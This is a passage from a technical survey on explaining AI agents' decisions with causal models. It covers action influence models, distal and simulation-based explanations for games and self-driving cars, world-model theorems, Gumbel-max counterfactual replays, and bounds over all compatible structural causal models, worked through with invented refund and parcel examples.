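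Changes to the activations did far less. Pushing them towards a chosen move produced that move in 3.6% of cases, the same rate as a random push of equal size. Replacing all the activations for the last twelve or so words and word fragments of the reasoning worked in at most 21% of cases. But Okcu and colleagues chose this place in the network because it showed how decided the model was, and they did not change the model's beliefs about the maze. To test whether those beliefs drive its moves, someone would have to replace, for example, its belief that it holds the key and see whether it still heads for the door.

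## Causal models that link actions to outcomes

Expected values rank actions but don't describe how each action produces its result. In the refund case, checking an order was worth 3.4 and refunding at once was worth −5. Two shops could have these same values for different reasons. In the first, the order record exposes invalid claims, and the agent refuses them. In the second, the record contains nothing useful, but the check takes a day, and people with invalid claims give up while they wait. An agent that knows only how often each action ends well will act the same way in both shops. If both shops made their checks instant, checking would keep its value in the first and lose it in the second, and nobody could predict this difference from the expected values alone.

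A causal graph has a node for each variable and an arrow from each cause to its direct effects. In the first shop, the arrows run from the check to what the agent knows, then to its refusal, and then to the money saved. In the second, they run from the check to a delay, then to the customer's withdrawal, and then to the money saved. The graph specifies which variables enter each equation of a structural causal model, but not the form of the equations.

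### Reading "why" and "why not" from a graph

Many agents use reinforcement learning, in which they try actions and adjust to the rewards. "Model-free" agents learn which actions pay off without explicitly learning to predict what those actions do, so an explainer can't read a causal chain from their design. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Through a Causal Lens* (Madumal, Miller and colleagues, 2020) supplies the chain with a second model, trained alongside the agent. This "action influence model" is a structural causal model (SCM) in which each arrow is labeled with an action, and each variable has a separate equation for every action that affects it.

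People draw the causal graph by hand, and a program learns the equations while the agent trains. It learns them from stored records, each containing a state, the action taken, the reward and the next state. Each record updates only the equations for its action.

The main example is an agent that plays a simplified version of StarCraft II, a strategy game in which players build a base, raise an army and attack. The agent has four actions, and the graph has nine state variables. Building a supply depot raises the number of depots, which, together with the number of barracks, determines how many units the agent has after it trains marines. The number of units determines how many enemy units and buildings the agent destroys, and the reward depends on those losses.

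When a user asks, "Why did you build a supply depot?", the program starts at the variable that the action changes and follows the arrows to the rewards. If the chain is long, it keeps only the first variable, the variables just before the rewards, and the rewards. The depot's chain is short enough to keep whole. More depots lead to more units, which lead to more destruction.

To answer "Why not build barracks?", the program compares two states. In the actual state, the agent has 12 workers, 1 depot, 2 barracks and 22 units, and it has destroyed 10 enemy units and 7 buildings. In the other state, barracks would have been the right choice, according to the model. That state has 3 depots and is otherwise the same. The program inserts the difference, 1 depot versus 3, into a template. The user reads that building a depot is more desirable because the aim is to have more depots, and that the agent's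 goal is to destroy more units and buildings.

The sentence leaves out the most informative part, the 1 and the 3. The number of units and the destruction are also identical in the two states, so the answer shows when barracks would be the better choice, but not what barracks would have led to in this game. The model could not easily show that, because it sets every state variable to its observed value and ignores the noise terms, whereas a counterfactual about a particular run has to keep that run's noise fixed.

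Madumal and colleagues tested the explanations on 120 people, divided evenly among four conditions. One group saw only video of the game. A second also read which variables an action was likely to increase. A third received causal explanations from the ordinary graph, and the fourth received them from a more detailed graph. Each person watched five clips and could ask "why" and "why not" questions, then predicted the agent's next action in eight new clips. A correct prediction earned 2 points and "I don't know" earned 1.

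| Condition | Average score out of 16 |
|---|---|
| Video only | 8.5 |
| Relevant variables | 9.0 |
| Causal explanation | 10.9 |
| Detailed causal explanation | 10.2 |

People made better predictions with the ordinary causal explanations than with the video (p = 0.006) or the relevant variables (p = 0.034). When Madumal and colleagues gave no points for "I don't know", people averaged about 5.5 correct predictions out of 8 with causal explanations and 4.2 with video alone. The detailed version, which showed more of the graph, was not significantly better than either baseline. Causal explanations did not significantly increase people's trust in the agent or their ratings of their own understanding.

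### Why the action was good and why the agent chose it

The equations of an action influence model describe the game, not the agent's policy. *Distal Explanations for Model-free Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2020) concludes that such a model explains why an action would be a good idea, which may differ from why the agent chose it. An agent that builds depots out of fixed habit would receive the same explanation as one that builds them because it has too few.

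The distal method therefore replaces the equations with a decision tree trained on pairs of states and actions to imitate the agent. The tree has only as many leaves as the agent has actions, which keeps it readable. To explain a choice, the program follows the tree's tests from the root to the action and keeps only those whose variables lie on the action's causal chain. In one example, the agent builds a depot when it has 4 units and 1 barracks. The chain from depots to rewards passes through units but not through barracks, so the explanation includes only the units.

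To answer a "why not" question, the program moves a value just past one of the tree's thresholds and checks what the tree would choose. Suppose the tree picks a depot when the agent has at most 5 units and more than 2 barracks, and the agent has 3 barracks. Lowering the number of barracks to 1.99 makes the tree pick barracks instead, so the program answers that the agent already has enough barracks.

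The word "distal" refers to a later action that the present one makes possible. The researchers asked 30 people to explain agents' behaviour in their own words, and the agent's later actions were the third most common element in the 240 explanations collected. People said, for example, that the agent wanted barracks so that it could train soldiers. To include later actions in the program's explanations, the researchers trained a recurrent neural network, which processes sequences, to predict the later action from the preceding states and actions. The program mentions the prediction only if the action lies on the same causal chain. A user who asks why the agent trained a marine instead of building barracks reads that the agent has too few units, that more will enable it to attack, and that it wants to destroy the enemy's units and buildings.

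The tree predicted the agents' next actions better than the equations did in all six test environments. It was right 97% of the time in StarCraft II but only 68% of the time for a simulated walking robot, so in nearly a third of the robot's decisions it would have explained an action the robot did not take. Even when the tree predicts an action correctly, the agent may have chosen it for reasons other than those in the explanation.

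In a study with 90 people, distal explanations clearly improved on causal ones in only one of three tasks. In that task, people built something together with the agent, and the researchers asked them what they themselves would do next. They answered correctly 81% of the time with distal explanations, 50% with causal ones and 46% with none. In the other two tasks, people predicted the actions of an agent that was fighting or carrying out a rescue. They again scored highest with distal explanations, but the difference from causal ones could have been due to chance. The researchers don't explain why the results differed between tasks. A likely reason is that people working with an agent have to prepare for its next step, while people watching it can often guess that step.

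### Simulating the scene again

Both methods need somebody to draw the graph, which is hard on a road because the cars that matter keep changing. *Causal Explanations for Sequential Decision-Making in Multi-Agent Systems* (Gyevnar, Wang and colleagues, 2024) presents CEMA, a method that doesn't need a fixed graph. It needs only a program that can simulate how a scene might continue, with probabilities for what each vehicle does. The paper applies CEMA to a self-driving car whose planner already contains such a program.

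In their first scenario, another car cuts in front of the self-driving car and slows down, and the self-driving car changes lanes. A passenger asks why. CEMA answers in three steps:

1. It rolls the scene back to a moment before the lane change, so that the change has not yet happened.
2. It simulates 100 continuations from that moment. For each it records what all the vehicles did, what rewards the self-driving car earned, and whether the lane change occurred.
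3. It ranks possible causes by how strongly they go with the presence of the lane change across the 100 continuations.

The third step has two versions, because "why" can ask for a purpose or for a mechanism. A teleological explanation gives the purpose. For each part of the reward, such as travel time, collisions or harsh acceleration, CEMA computes

average reward in continuations with the action − average reward in continuations without it,

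and ranks the parts by the size of the difference. Here travel time comes first, so the passenger hears that changing lanes will decrease the time to the goal.

A mechanistic explanation describes what the other vehicles did. CEMA represents each continuation by yes-or-no features, such as "vehicle 1 is slower than us" or "vehicle 1 turns right". It then fits a logistic regression, a simple formula that predicts from these features whether the lane change occurs, and ranks the features by their weights. For these explanations, it rolls the scene back further, to before the previous action. It also treats the time before and after the start of the lane change separately, because a feature that favours the action early on and counts against it later could otherwise cancel out. When the passenger asks why changing lanes is faster, CEMA answers that vehicle 1 will be slower and, when asked again,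 that it will decelerate and turn right.

Across four scenarios, the causes CEMA identified agreed with experts' explanations. CEMA still ranked the right causes first when Gyevnar and colleagues added lanes and cars to the first scenario, bringing it to 20 vehicles and 180 features. They also collected explanations from 54 people and asked another 200 to rate a mixture of CEMA's explanations and the best human ones. CEMA's averaged about 3.3 out of 5. The human ones scored 0.16 lower, a difference that could be due to chance. When no highlighting showed which explanations were CEMA's, the difference was 0.22 and statistically significant. People's trust in self-driving cars rose slightly after they read both kinds of explanation, but it remained low.

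The simulator's predictions come from the car's own planner, so the explanations can repeat the planner's mistakes. If the planner wrongly expects vehicle 1 to turn right, CEMA will cite the turn. This correctly explains why the car changed lanes, because the car acted on that expectation, but it is a false account of what the lane change achieved. A passenger who hears "because vehicle 1 is turning right" can't tell whether the explanation describes the car's reason for changing lanes or the actual effect of doing so.

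### When the graph or the simulator is wrong

The output of these methods depends on a graph or simulator that the explainer assumes is correct. Madumal and colleagues concede that someone must supply the graph beforehand, but argue that people can specify the direction of causes by hand fairly easily and then test it against data. However, people may not be able to use data to test whether a variable is missing.

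This example uses three variables from the refund case: whether a claim looks suspicious, whether the agent checks it, and whether the case ends with the wrong outcome. In an invented log of 1,000 claims, the agent checks 90% of suspicious claims and 10% of ordinary ones. Whether a claim looks suspicious affects both the agent's decision to check it and the outcome.

| Claims | Number | Ended wrongly | Rate |
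|---|---|---|---|
| Suspicious, checked | 180 | 36 | 20% |
| Suspicious, not checked | 20 | 10 | 50% |
| Ordinary, checked | 80 | 2 | 2.5% |
| Ordinary, not checked | 720 | 36 | 5% |
| All checked | 260 | 38 | 14.6% |
| All not checked | 740 | 46 | 6.2% |

If the graph contains only an arrow from checking to the ending, the learned equation takes its numbers from the last two rows. The explanation will then be that checking more than doubles the risk of a wrong ending. But checking helps with both kinds of claim. With suspicion in the graph as a common cause, the explainer can average over the kinds of claim in the proportions in which they arrive:

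P(wrong | do(check)) = 0.2 × 0.20 + 0.8 × 0.025 = 0.06,

P(wrong | do(no check)) = 0.2 × 0.50 + 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.14.

So checking more than halves the risk, and leaving out one variable has reversed the explanation.

A bigger log would only make the misleading rates more precise. Testing the model's predictions would not expose the error either, since the equation without suspicion correctly predicts how checked and unchecked claims end, as long as the agent keeps choosing which claims to check in the same way. If nobody recorded suspicion, the data cannot show whether checking helps or harms, because the possible ranges of risk with and without checking overlap. The 740 unchecked claims might all have ended well if checked, or all badly, so the risk with checking could be anywhere from 3.8% to 77.8%. The risk without checking could likewise be anywhere from 4.6% to 30.6%. Having the agent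 check a random sample of claims would show whether checking helps or harms, because suspicion could then no longer influence which claims it checks.

A common cause of this kind has to influence the agent somehow, for example through something the agent saw. An explainer who includes everything the agent's choice depended on therefore avoids this particular error. That is feasible for a game agent that acts on a short list of numbers. It is harder for a language-model agent that reads a customer's whole message, because the missing variable might be the tone of one sentence.

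CEMA can make the same mistake even with a perfect simulator. Suppose the car in front slows down in half the continuations, and the self-driving car changes lanes only then. The trip takes 40 seconds behind the slow car, 32 after a lane change, and 30 when nobody slows down. Continuations with a lane change average 32 seconds and those without it average 30, so the lane change appears to lengthen the trip by 2 seconds when it actually shortens it by 8. Gyevnar and colleagues model their comparison on randomized trials, but those assign treatment by chance, whereas here the lane change would depend on the traffic. Simulating the same traffic twice, once with the lane change forced and once with it forbidden, would remove the problem. In their own scenario, the estimated effect on travel time had the right sign.

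One test of the simulator's accuracy blended its predictions with a uniform distribution, which made the other cars' possible behaviours closer to equally likely. The ranking of causes hardly changed. This is reassuring if the simulator is vague, but much less so if it is confidently wrong or omits something, such as a pedestrian the car's sensors detected. That is because blending changes how often each behaviour occurs but not its consequences.

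Simulation can also help find the causal graph. Howard and Kunze (2023), in *Simulation-Based Counterfactual Causal Discovery on Real World Driver Behaviour*, looked for causal links between drivers' decisions in 3,396 scenes from real traffic. In each scene, one car follows another and a third drives independently, so a correct method should find a link from the leader to the follower and none that involves the third car. They report that their method, which changes drivers' decisions in simulation, identified the links significantly better than methods that rely on observation alone. They still had to assume how cars move and how drivers pursue a target speed, so the links they found depend on those assumptions. They also name the need for a simulator as a limitation.

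### Must a capable agent have learned the right model?

Two theorems suggest an alternative to drawing a causal model by hand. If an agent can only be competent by learning how its environment works, an explainer might extract the model from the agent.

Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, consider an agent that makes one decision and stays near the best possible result when somebody changes its environment. The agent knows what has changed but cannot retrain. They prove that the agent's choices across a large enough set of such changes determine an approximate causal graph, with probabilities, of everything that influences the payoff. The graph is exact if the agent always achieves the best possible result. Otherwise, weak causal links may be missing, and the error in the probabilities grows in proportion to the agent's shortfall from the best result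 while that shortfall is small.

The proof relies on finding the point at which the agent's decision changes. With the payoffs used earlier, an agent choosing between refunding and refusing should refund when the probability of a valid claim exceeds two thirds. Suppose somebody replaces a random share q of the claims with valid ones and tells the agent the share. If an ordinary claim is valid with probability p, the overall probability becomes q + (1 − q)p. If an optimal agent switches from refusing to refunding at q = 1/3, then p must be 1/2. Repeating this while setting other variables to chosen values, such as how roughly the courier handled the parcel, shows which of them affect p and by how much.

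The theorem's assumptions are demanding. The agent must cope with changes to every relevant variable in the environment, including hidden ones, and with random mixtures of such changes. The best decision must depend on the environment, and the theorem excludes a few finely balanced environments in which some variable never affects the expected payoff. The agent's decision must also not affect the payoff by changing the environment. A refund decision meets this condition, because paying a claim doesn't make it valid. Richens and Everitt expect the result to extend to agents that don't meet it, such as those that build depots or change lanes, but have not proved this.

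Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, do cover agents that act repeatedly. Their environment is an MDP without rewards. It has finitely many states, each reachable from every other, its probabilities never change, and the agent sees the state in full. The agent receives goals that consist of up to n steps in order, and for each goal its chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best achievable chance. The agent's policy then determines an estimate P̂ of every transition probability P, with

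|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

The estimate comes from giving the agent a choice between two goals and observing which one it pursues, since a competent agent tends to pursue the likelier one. For an agent that handles goals of 51 steps with δ = 0.1, the error bound is about 0.11 for a probability of 0.5. For a probability of 0.01 it is about 0.02, so the agent's policy might not distinguish a 1% risk from no risk. This matters because explanations often concern rare events, such as a double payment.

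Richens and colleagues also tried the method on agents in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. The agents failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's condition, but the average error was still low and fell as the agents mastered longer goals. However, if an agent pursues only immediate results, its policy contains no information about the transition probabilities, even if the agent is optimal.

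The two theorems at most give an explainer something to compare a hand-drawn graph with; they don't show that the graph is correct. Extracting the model requires the agent's choices under many goals or many altered environments, but an explainer often has the record of only one run. Richens and colleagues stress that their proof shows the policy contains a model, not that the agent uses it to plan. Their result doesn't cover agents that can't see the whole state, such as the refund agent. It also doesn't settle the direction of causation between variables that change together, because almost any set of transition probabilities is consistent with an arrow in either direction.

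The guarantees are also weakest after an agent has failed, when people most want an explanation. Both theorems recover the true workings of the environment, to the extent that the agent is competent. Explaining a mistake requires the agent's own model of the environment, including its errors. Richens and colleagues show that their procedure returns this model, with the same error bound, if the agent's success rate, as judged by its own model, is close to the best possible. This assumes that the agent has such a model and acts consistently on it, which is doubtful for the language model that correctly reported a wall in the maze and then walked into it.

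## What would have happened had the agent acted differently

When a run fails, people often ask whether a different action would have succeeded. As with the lamp refund, the explainer answers by inferring the run's noise in a structural causal model (SCM) and replaying the run with another action. If the run has several steps, the explainer has to do this at each one.

In an invented example, a shop's agent needs a customer to confirm an address before a parcel can leave. Each day the agent can email, with a 0.5 probability of getting an answer, or phone, with a 0.8 probability. In the recorded run, it emailed once a day for three days. The customer answered only the third email, so the parcel waited three days. Would phoning have been quicker?

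### Replaying a run with the same noise

In the SCM version of an MDP, the next state is a function of the current state, the action and a noise term:

Sₜ₊₁ = f(Sₜ, Aₜ, Uₜ).

The action comes from the policy, and the noise Uₜ at each step is independent of the noise at other steps. The function f fits the MDP if f(s, a, Uₜ) equals s′ with probability P(s′ | s, a) for every state s, action a and next state s′.

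Suppose that at step t the agent was in state sₜ, took action aₜ and reached sₜ₊₁. The explainer keeps only the noise values that would have produced this step and asks where they would have led from some state s under some action a:

P̃ₜ(s′ | s, a) = P( f(s, a, Uₜ) = s′ | f(sₜ, aₜ, Uₜ) = sₜ₊₁ ).

Doing this for every step gives the counterfactual MDP. It has the same states, actions and rewards as the original, but it starts where the recorded run started, and its transition probabilities differ from step to step. Repeating the recorded action in the recorded state always leads to the recorded next state. An email on the first day of the replay is therefore certain to fail, although emails generally work half the time. If a different action leads to a state the agent never visited, the noise inferred for that step still applies there.

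Independence between steps is a substantial assumption. It means a customer's silence on Monday has no bearing on Tuesday. If some customers never open emails, the modeller has to include that trait in the state.

### The Gumbel-max model

The chance that a phone call would have worked depends on f, which nothing so far determines. The usual choice for f is the Gumbel-max model. Oberst and Sontag (2019) introduced it for this purpose in *Counterfactual Off-Policy Evaluation with Gumbel-Max Structural Causal Models*. They wanted to find individual patients for whom a learned treatment policy would have changed the outcome.

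The model builds on an older method of drawing random outcomes. For each outcome i, with probability pᵢ, the method draws a number uᵢ uniformly between 0 and 1 and converts it into "Gumbel" noise, gᵢ = −log(−log uᵢ). The outcome with the highest score, log pᵢ + gᵢ, is selected, and each outcome is selected with probability pᵢ. This is like a race in which outcome i arrives after a random waiting time that averages 1/pᵢ, and the earliest arrival wins. For a different action, the model changes the probabilities but keeps the same noise.

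Knowing which outcome won narrows down the possible noise values but doesn't determine them. The simplest way to infer the noise is to draw it repeatedly and discard every draw in which another outcome wins. Oberst and Sontag also describe a faster way, which works because the winning score is independent of which outcome won. A program draws the winning score first, then draws the losing scores from Gumbel distributions cut off at that value. Subtracting log pᵢ from each score leaves the noise.

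Sinnott, Karimi and Kohandel (2026), in *Probabilistic Counterfactual Inference for Discrete Outcomes in Gaussian-Process Causal Models*, work through an example with three outcomes. Their probabilities were 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 in the recorded case, where outcome 1 happened, and a change to the cause makes them 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5. One draw of the noise gives these rounded scores:

| Outcome | Inferred noise | Recorded score | Score after the change |
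|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.03 | 0.67 (wins) | −0.58 |
| 2 | 0.23 | −1.38 | −0.97 |
| 3 | 1.86 | −0.45 | 1.16 (wins) |

In this draw, outcome 3 would have happened instead. Another draw may give another answer, so the program averages over many.

For the chance that an outcome stays the same, there is an exact formula. Write p for the recorded probabilities and q for the new ones. In terms of the race, outcome i wins both times only if its waiting time beats every rival's under p and again under q. Lorberbom, Maddison and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Generalized Gumbel-max Causal Mechanisms*, show that this has probability

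1 / (1 + Σⱼ max(pⱼ/pᵢ, qⱼ/qᵢ)),

where the sum runs over the other outcomes. For the parcel, let i be "no answer". The chance that both an email and a phone call would go unanswered is 1 / (1 + max(0.5/0.5, 0.8/0.2)) = 1/5. Emails go unanswered half the time, so when one has failed, a call would also have failed with probability 0.2/0.5 = 0.4. It would have worked with probability 0.6.

### Counterfactual stability

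Oberst and Sontag chose this model because other functions that fit the same probabilities can give odd results. Suppose four outcomes have probabilities 0.25, 0.25, 0.3 and 0.2, and another action would change these to 0, 0.25, 0.25 and 0.5. A simple SCM lays the outcomes end to end on a line from 0 to 1, each with a length equal to its probability, and picks the one under a random point. If outcome 2 happened, the point lies between 0.25 and 0.5. The other action would then certainly have led to outcome 3 if the outcomes are ordered 1, 2, 3, 4, but certainly to outcome 4 if they are ordered 1, 2, 4, 3.

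The switch to outcome 3 is hard to accept. The other action leaves outcome 2 as likely as before and makes outcome 3 less likely, yet the model replaces 2 with 3. Counterfactual stability forbids this. If outcome i happened, outcome j can replace it only when

qⱼ/pⱼ > qᵢ/pᵢ,

that is, when the change of action favours j more than i, in proportion. Gumbel-max always meets this condition. The noise stays fixed, so j can overtake i only if its log-probability rises by more. Here the model keeps outcome 2 with probability 0.77 and otherwise replaces it with outcome 4.

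With only two outcomes, stability amounts to monotonicity, an assumption that epidemiologists already use. Monotonicity means that switching to an action with a higher chance of success never turns a success into a failure. Under this assumption, if A failed and B succeeds more often, B would have succeeded with probability (p_B − p_A)/(1 − p_A), which for the parcel is again 0.3/0.5 = 0.6.

### The best sequence with a few changes

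A run of 20 steps has too many alternatives to show them all, so someone has to choose which to show. *Counterfactual Explanations in Sequential Decision Making Under Uncertainty* (Tsirtsis, De and Gomez Rodriguez, 2021) presents a method for finding the best alternative that differs from the recorded run in at most k actions. A small k keeps the explanation short and close to what the agent did.

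They build the counterfactual MDP with Gumbel-max and add a counter of the changes made so far to each state. Let h(s, r, c) be the highest expected reward over the last r steps, starting from state s with at most c changes left. At each step, the program either repeats the recorded action aₜ and keeps all its changes, or takes the best other action and uses one up:

h(s, r, c) = max( R(s, aₜ) + Σ P̃ₜ(s′ | s, aₜ) h(s′, r − 1, c), maxₐ [ R(s, a) + Σ P̃ₜ(s′ | s, a) h(s′, r − 1, c − 1) ] ).

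The sums run over the next states s′, and the inner maximum is over the actions other than aₜ. With no changes left, only the first option remains. The program uses dynamic programming, working backwards from the last step. Its running time grows in proportion to the number of actions, the length of the run, the square of the number of states, and k.

For the parcel, each day that begins without a confirmed address counts as one waiting day. The table shows the expected number of remaining waiting days if the address is unconfirmed.

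| Start of | No changes left | One change left | Two changes left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Day 2 | 2 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| Day 1 | 3 | 1.8 | 1.56 |

Suppose only one of the agent's actions can be changed. Phoning on day 2 means waiting that day plus a 0.4 chance of another, an expected 1.4 days from then. Counting from day 1, the expected wait is 1 + 1.4 = 2.4 days if the agent phones on day 2, compared with 1 + 0.4 × 2 = 1.8 days if it phones on day 1. The best explanation is therefore that a call on the first day would have cut the expected wait from 3 days to 1.8.

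When up to two changes are allowed, the program returns a policy of phoning on day 1 and phoning again on day 2 if nobody answers. This policy uses one change in 60% of replays and two in the other 40%. The same recorded run therefore has several explanations, each the best for a different way the replay might go.

Tsirtsis and colleagues first tried the method on simulated processes with 20 states, 10 actions and 20 steps. The simulated decision-maker took the optimal action 95% of the time and a different, random action the rest of the time. In all 500 recorded runs, the changes improved the expected outcome, and the improvement grew with k. The researchers acknowledge that this is unsurprising, because the program could always have repeated the recorded actions. An improvement also does not show that the decision-maker made a mistake, because the program chooses its changes with hindsight.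 When the processes were more random, the relative improvement was larger, but the number of distinct explanations rose quickly with k, so Tsirtsis and colleagues recommend a small k.

Tsirtsis and colleagues also used records of 73 patients who received cognitive behavioural therapy for depression in a clinical trial. The state was one of five levels of symptom severity, the action was the theme of the weekly session, and less severe symptoms earned more reward. Changing the themes of up to three sessions would have raised the reward only a little for most patients, but by more than 3% for one in five. They infer that most therapists' choices were nearly optimal.

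For one patient, the expected gain was 9.5%. The changes clustered in three sessions, the first of which came when the patient began to get worse again. They mostly replaced work on changing thought patterns with "behavioural activation", which encourages patients to take up pleasant activities and improve their daily routine. A clinical psychologist who had worked on the trial found this sensible, since work on thought patterns is very hard when symptoms are severe.

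Her judgement supports the general advice more than the claim about this patient. The researchers also estimated probabilities for 55 combinations of severity and theme from fewer than 1,500 transitions. Therapists presumably considered more than a five-level score when choosing themes, so something that affected both the choice of theme and recovery could have distorted these estimates, as suspicion distorted the checking rates in the refund log.

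### One set of probabilities, many answers

Better estimates would not remove the deeper difficulty, which is already present in one day of the parcel example. Action A, the email, succeeds with probability 0.5, and action B, the phone call, with probability 0.8. The agent took A, and it failed. Every SCM for this step divides all possible days into four kinds, according to which of the two actions would work:

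| Model | Both work | Only A works | Only B works | Neither works | Chance that B would have worked, given that A failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gumbel-max | 0.5 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.3/0.5 = 0.6 |
| Independent noise | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.4/0.5 = 0.8 |
| Opposite failures | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5/0.5 = 1 |

Under Gumbel-max, a customer who would answer an email would also answer the phone, so the probability that only A works is 0 and the probability that only B works is 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3.

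With independent noise, each action has its own noise term, and whether a customer notices an email has nothing to do with whether they pick up the phone. The four probabilities are then products, such as 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 for "only B works". The call's chance of working stays at 0.8 after the email fails.

With opposite failures, a single noise term U, drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, affects the two results in opposite directions. The email works when U is below 0.5, and the call works when U is above 0.2. Whenever the email fails, U is at least 0.5, so the call would have worked. People who don't pick up the phone have a U of at most 0.2, so they would all have read the email.

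Every SCM gives a value from 0.6 to 1. If x is the probability of "only B works", then "neither works" has probability 0.5 − x, because emails fail half the time. That probability must be between 0 and 0.2, since calls fail at a total rate of 0.2. So x is between 0.3 and 0.5, and dividing by 0.5 gives the range from 0.6 to 1. Mixing the models in the table produces every value in between.

Suppose the shop assigns emails and calls at random to a million customers. It will learn almost exactly that emails work half the time and calls 80% of the time, but all three models predict those rates, so the experiment cannot distinguish them. As with the refund claims, each customer receives only one action. Sending both would not help, because a customer who has just read an email may ignore the phone. Lorberbom and colleagues note that experiments generally cannot settle counterfactual questions.

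Averaging over many replays doesn't reveal a wrong model either. Under Gumbel-max, calls would have worked in all the cases where emails worked and in 60% of those where emails failed, or 80% overall. With opposite failures, the figures are 60% and 100%, which also give 80% overall. Lally, Kazemi and Paoletti (2026), in *Robust Counterfactual Inference in Markov Decision Processes*, used Gumbel-max to predict how a better policy would do in a grid-navigation task from runs recorded under a worse one, and the average prediction was close to the truth. That is a good reason to trust Gumbel-max for averages, but not evidence that any single replay was right.

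Measuring another variable can help distinguish the models. Suppose the shop could see which customers were away from their computers, and found that emails failed with exactly those customers and that calls always reached them. Of the three models, only the one with opposite failures would fit.

### Whether to settle on one model

Lally and colleagues note in their work on statistical and causal uncertainty that many researchers still assume a single SCM, usually Gumbel-max. There are good reasons for this choice. Gumbel-max satisfies stability, which matches the common intuition that an outcome should change only if something made another outcome relatively more likely. It also works with any table of transition probabilities and gives one number, where the alternative may be a wide range. *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models*, a 2024 study of generated text, adds that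 Gumbel-max is the only model that fits if each possible outcome has a fixed score plus noise drawn independently from the same distribution, and the one with the highest total occurs. Transition probabilities cannot show that outcomes are produced this way.

Speed is now a weaker argument for Gumbel-max, which needs many random draws for each transition. The 2026 study of grid navigation and other tasks also computed bounds that cover a whole set of compatible SCMs. It used formulas that need no sampling, and this was 4 to 251 times faster.

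A single model can also be useful even when it is wrong. Oberst and Sontag simulated 1,000 patients with sepsis and trained a treatment policy on records from which they had removed blood glucose and diabetes. The policy scored higher than the one that had treated the patients, both in standard estimates and in Gumbel-max replays, but it was actually much worse. They then used the replays to find the 10% of patients who had died but would supposedly have lived under the new policy. In one such case, the policy would have stopped treatment while the patient's glucose was dangerously low. A doctor who compared the replay with the patient's full chart could see what the model was missing. In this kind of search, a false counterfactual wastes some of a reviewer's time, but it does more harm when someone presents it to a patient's family as the reason for a death.

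The lamp refund shows how wrong such an explanation can be. Refunding went wrong in 20% of cases, checking in 5% and refusing in 80%. Applying Gumbel-max to these rates alone gives a probability of 0.05/0.2 = 0.25 that a check would also have gone wrong, which agrees with the shop's own equations. But it also implies that refusing would certainly have gone wrong, because refusing goes wrong more often than refunding. In fact, refusing would certainly have gone right, since a refusal is right exactly when a refund is wrong. When there are only two outcomes, Gumbel-max never ranks a generally worse action above a generally better one, so it cannot show that a generally worse action was the right one in a particular case.

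*Counterfactual Analysis in Dynamic Latent State Models* (2022) shows that, with more than two outcomes, Gumbel-max is not the only SCM that satisfies stability, and criticises both Oberst and Sontag and Tsirtsis and colleagues for picking just one. It also gives a case in which stability is too permissive. Without treatment, a patient's outcome is bad, better or best with probabilities 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5. With treatment, these become 0.2, 0.2 and 0.6, and doctors know that the treatment never makes anyone worse. Yet for an untreated patient whose outcome was "better", stability allows that treatment would have led to "bad", and Gumbel-max gives this a probability of about 6%.

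A model that accounts for the order of the outcomes avoids this. It places them along a line from worst to best and uses the same random point with and without treatment. The patient would then have stayed at "better" with probability two thirds and otherwise reached "best". Sinnott and colleagues recommend this model for outcomes with a natural order and Gumbel-max for those without one. They tested this advice on simulated data in which a single noise term produced ordered outcomes. Gumbel-max fitted the outcome probabilities about as well as in cases where it was the right model, but its counterfactual probabilities were wrong by 0.23 to 0.27 on average, against 0.05 to 0.07 for the ordered model. These errors are total variation distances, the largest gap between the probabilities that two distributions give to any set of outcomes. As the training data increased from 100 to 1,000 examples,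 Gumbel-max's fit kept improving, but its counterfactual error levelled off at 0.21 to 0.24.

The simulation has the order built in, so the test measures the harm from a wrong choice but doesn't show which choice is right for real systems. Still, the severity levels in the therapy study have a natural order, so by this rule Tsirtsis and colleagues should have used the ordered model. They acknowledge that the usefulness of their explanations "crucially depends" on the structural causal model (SCM).

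Lorberbom and colleagues instead train a flexible family of models, which includes Gumbel-max, to do well on a chosen criterion, such as low variance in the estimated difference between two treatments. This makes the choice of model explicit, and it is reasonable for estimating an average, which is the same under every compatible model. But low variance does not make a model more likely to be correct about what would have happened in a single run.

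The choice of SCM matters less when the state is described in more detail. If the lamp model had recorded whether the shop had already paid, the results of refunding and refusing would both have been certain, and every compatible SCM would have given the same results.

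## Explanations that hold under every compatible model

An explainer who can't tell which structural causal model (SCM) is right can work out the answer under every SCM that fits the transition probabilities and report the whole range. For the parcel, the chance that a phone call would have worked on a day when an email failed was between 0.6 and 1. Finding that range took only a little algebra because there were two actions and two outcomes. Larger tasks need a general method, which must also allow for transition probabilities estimated from a limited number of runs.

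### Listing everything the noise could do

Zhang, Tian and Bareinboim (2021), in *Partial Counterfactual Identification from Observational and Experimental Data*, found a way to search all compatible SCMs at once. The noise in an SCM could be anything, such as a customer's mood or a spam filter, but it matters only because it determines what each action would lead to. One can therefore group noise values that have the same effects. Each group corresponds to a table that gives the next state for every state and action. In a canonical SCM, the noise only picks one of these tables. By varying the probabilities of the tables, a program can reproduce every counterfactual answer that any compatible SCM gives.

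In the parcel example, the four tables are the four kinds of day described earlier, such as days when only the call works. In general, an MDP with |S| states and |A| actions has |S|^(|S| × |A|) tables for each step.

Let θᵤ be the probability of table u. Suppose the agent was in state sₜ, took action aₜ and reached sₜ₊₁. The chance that action a in state s would have led to s′ is then

P̃(s′ | s, a) = (sum of θᵤ over the tables that contain both transitions) / P(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ).

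A solver finds the values of θ that minimize this quantity, and then those that maximize it. The probabilities must add up to 1 and reproduce the MDP, so for every s, a and s′, the tables in which action a leads from s to s′ must have a total probability of P(s′ | s, a). This is a linear program, which software solves routinely when it is small. But a four-by-four grid with four possible moves already has 16⁶⁴ tables, or about 10⁷⁷, which is too many for any computer to handle this way.

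### A formula in place of the search

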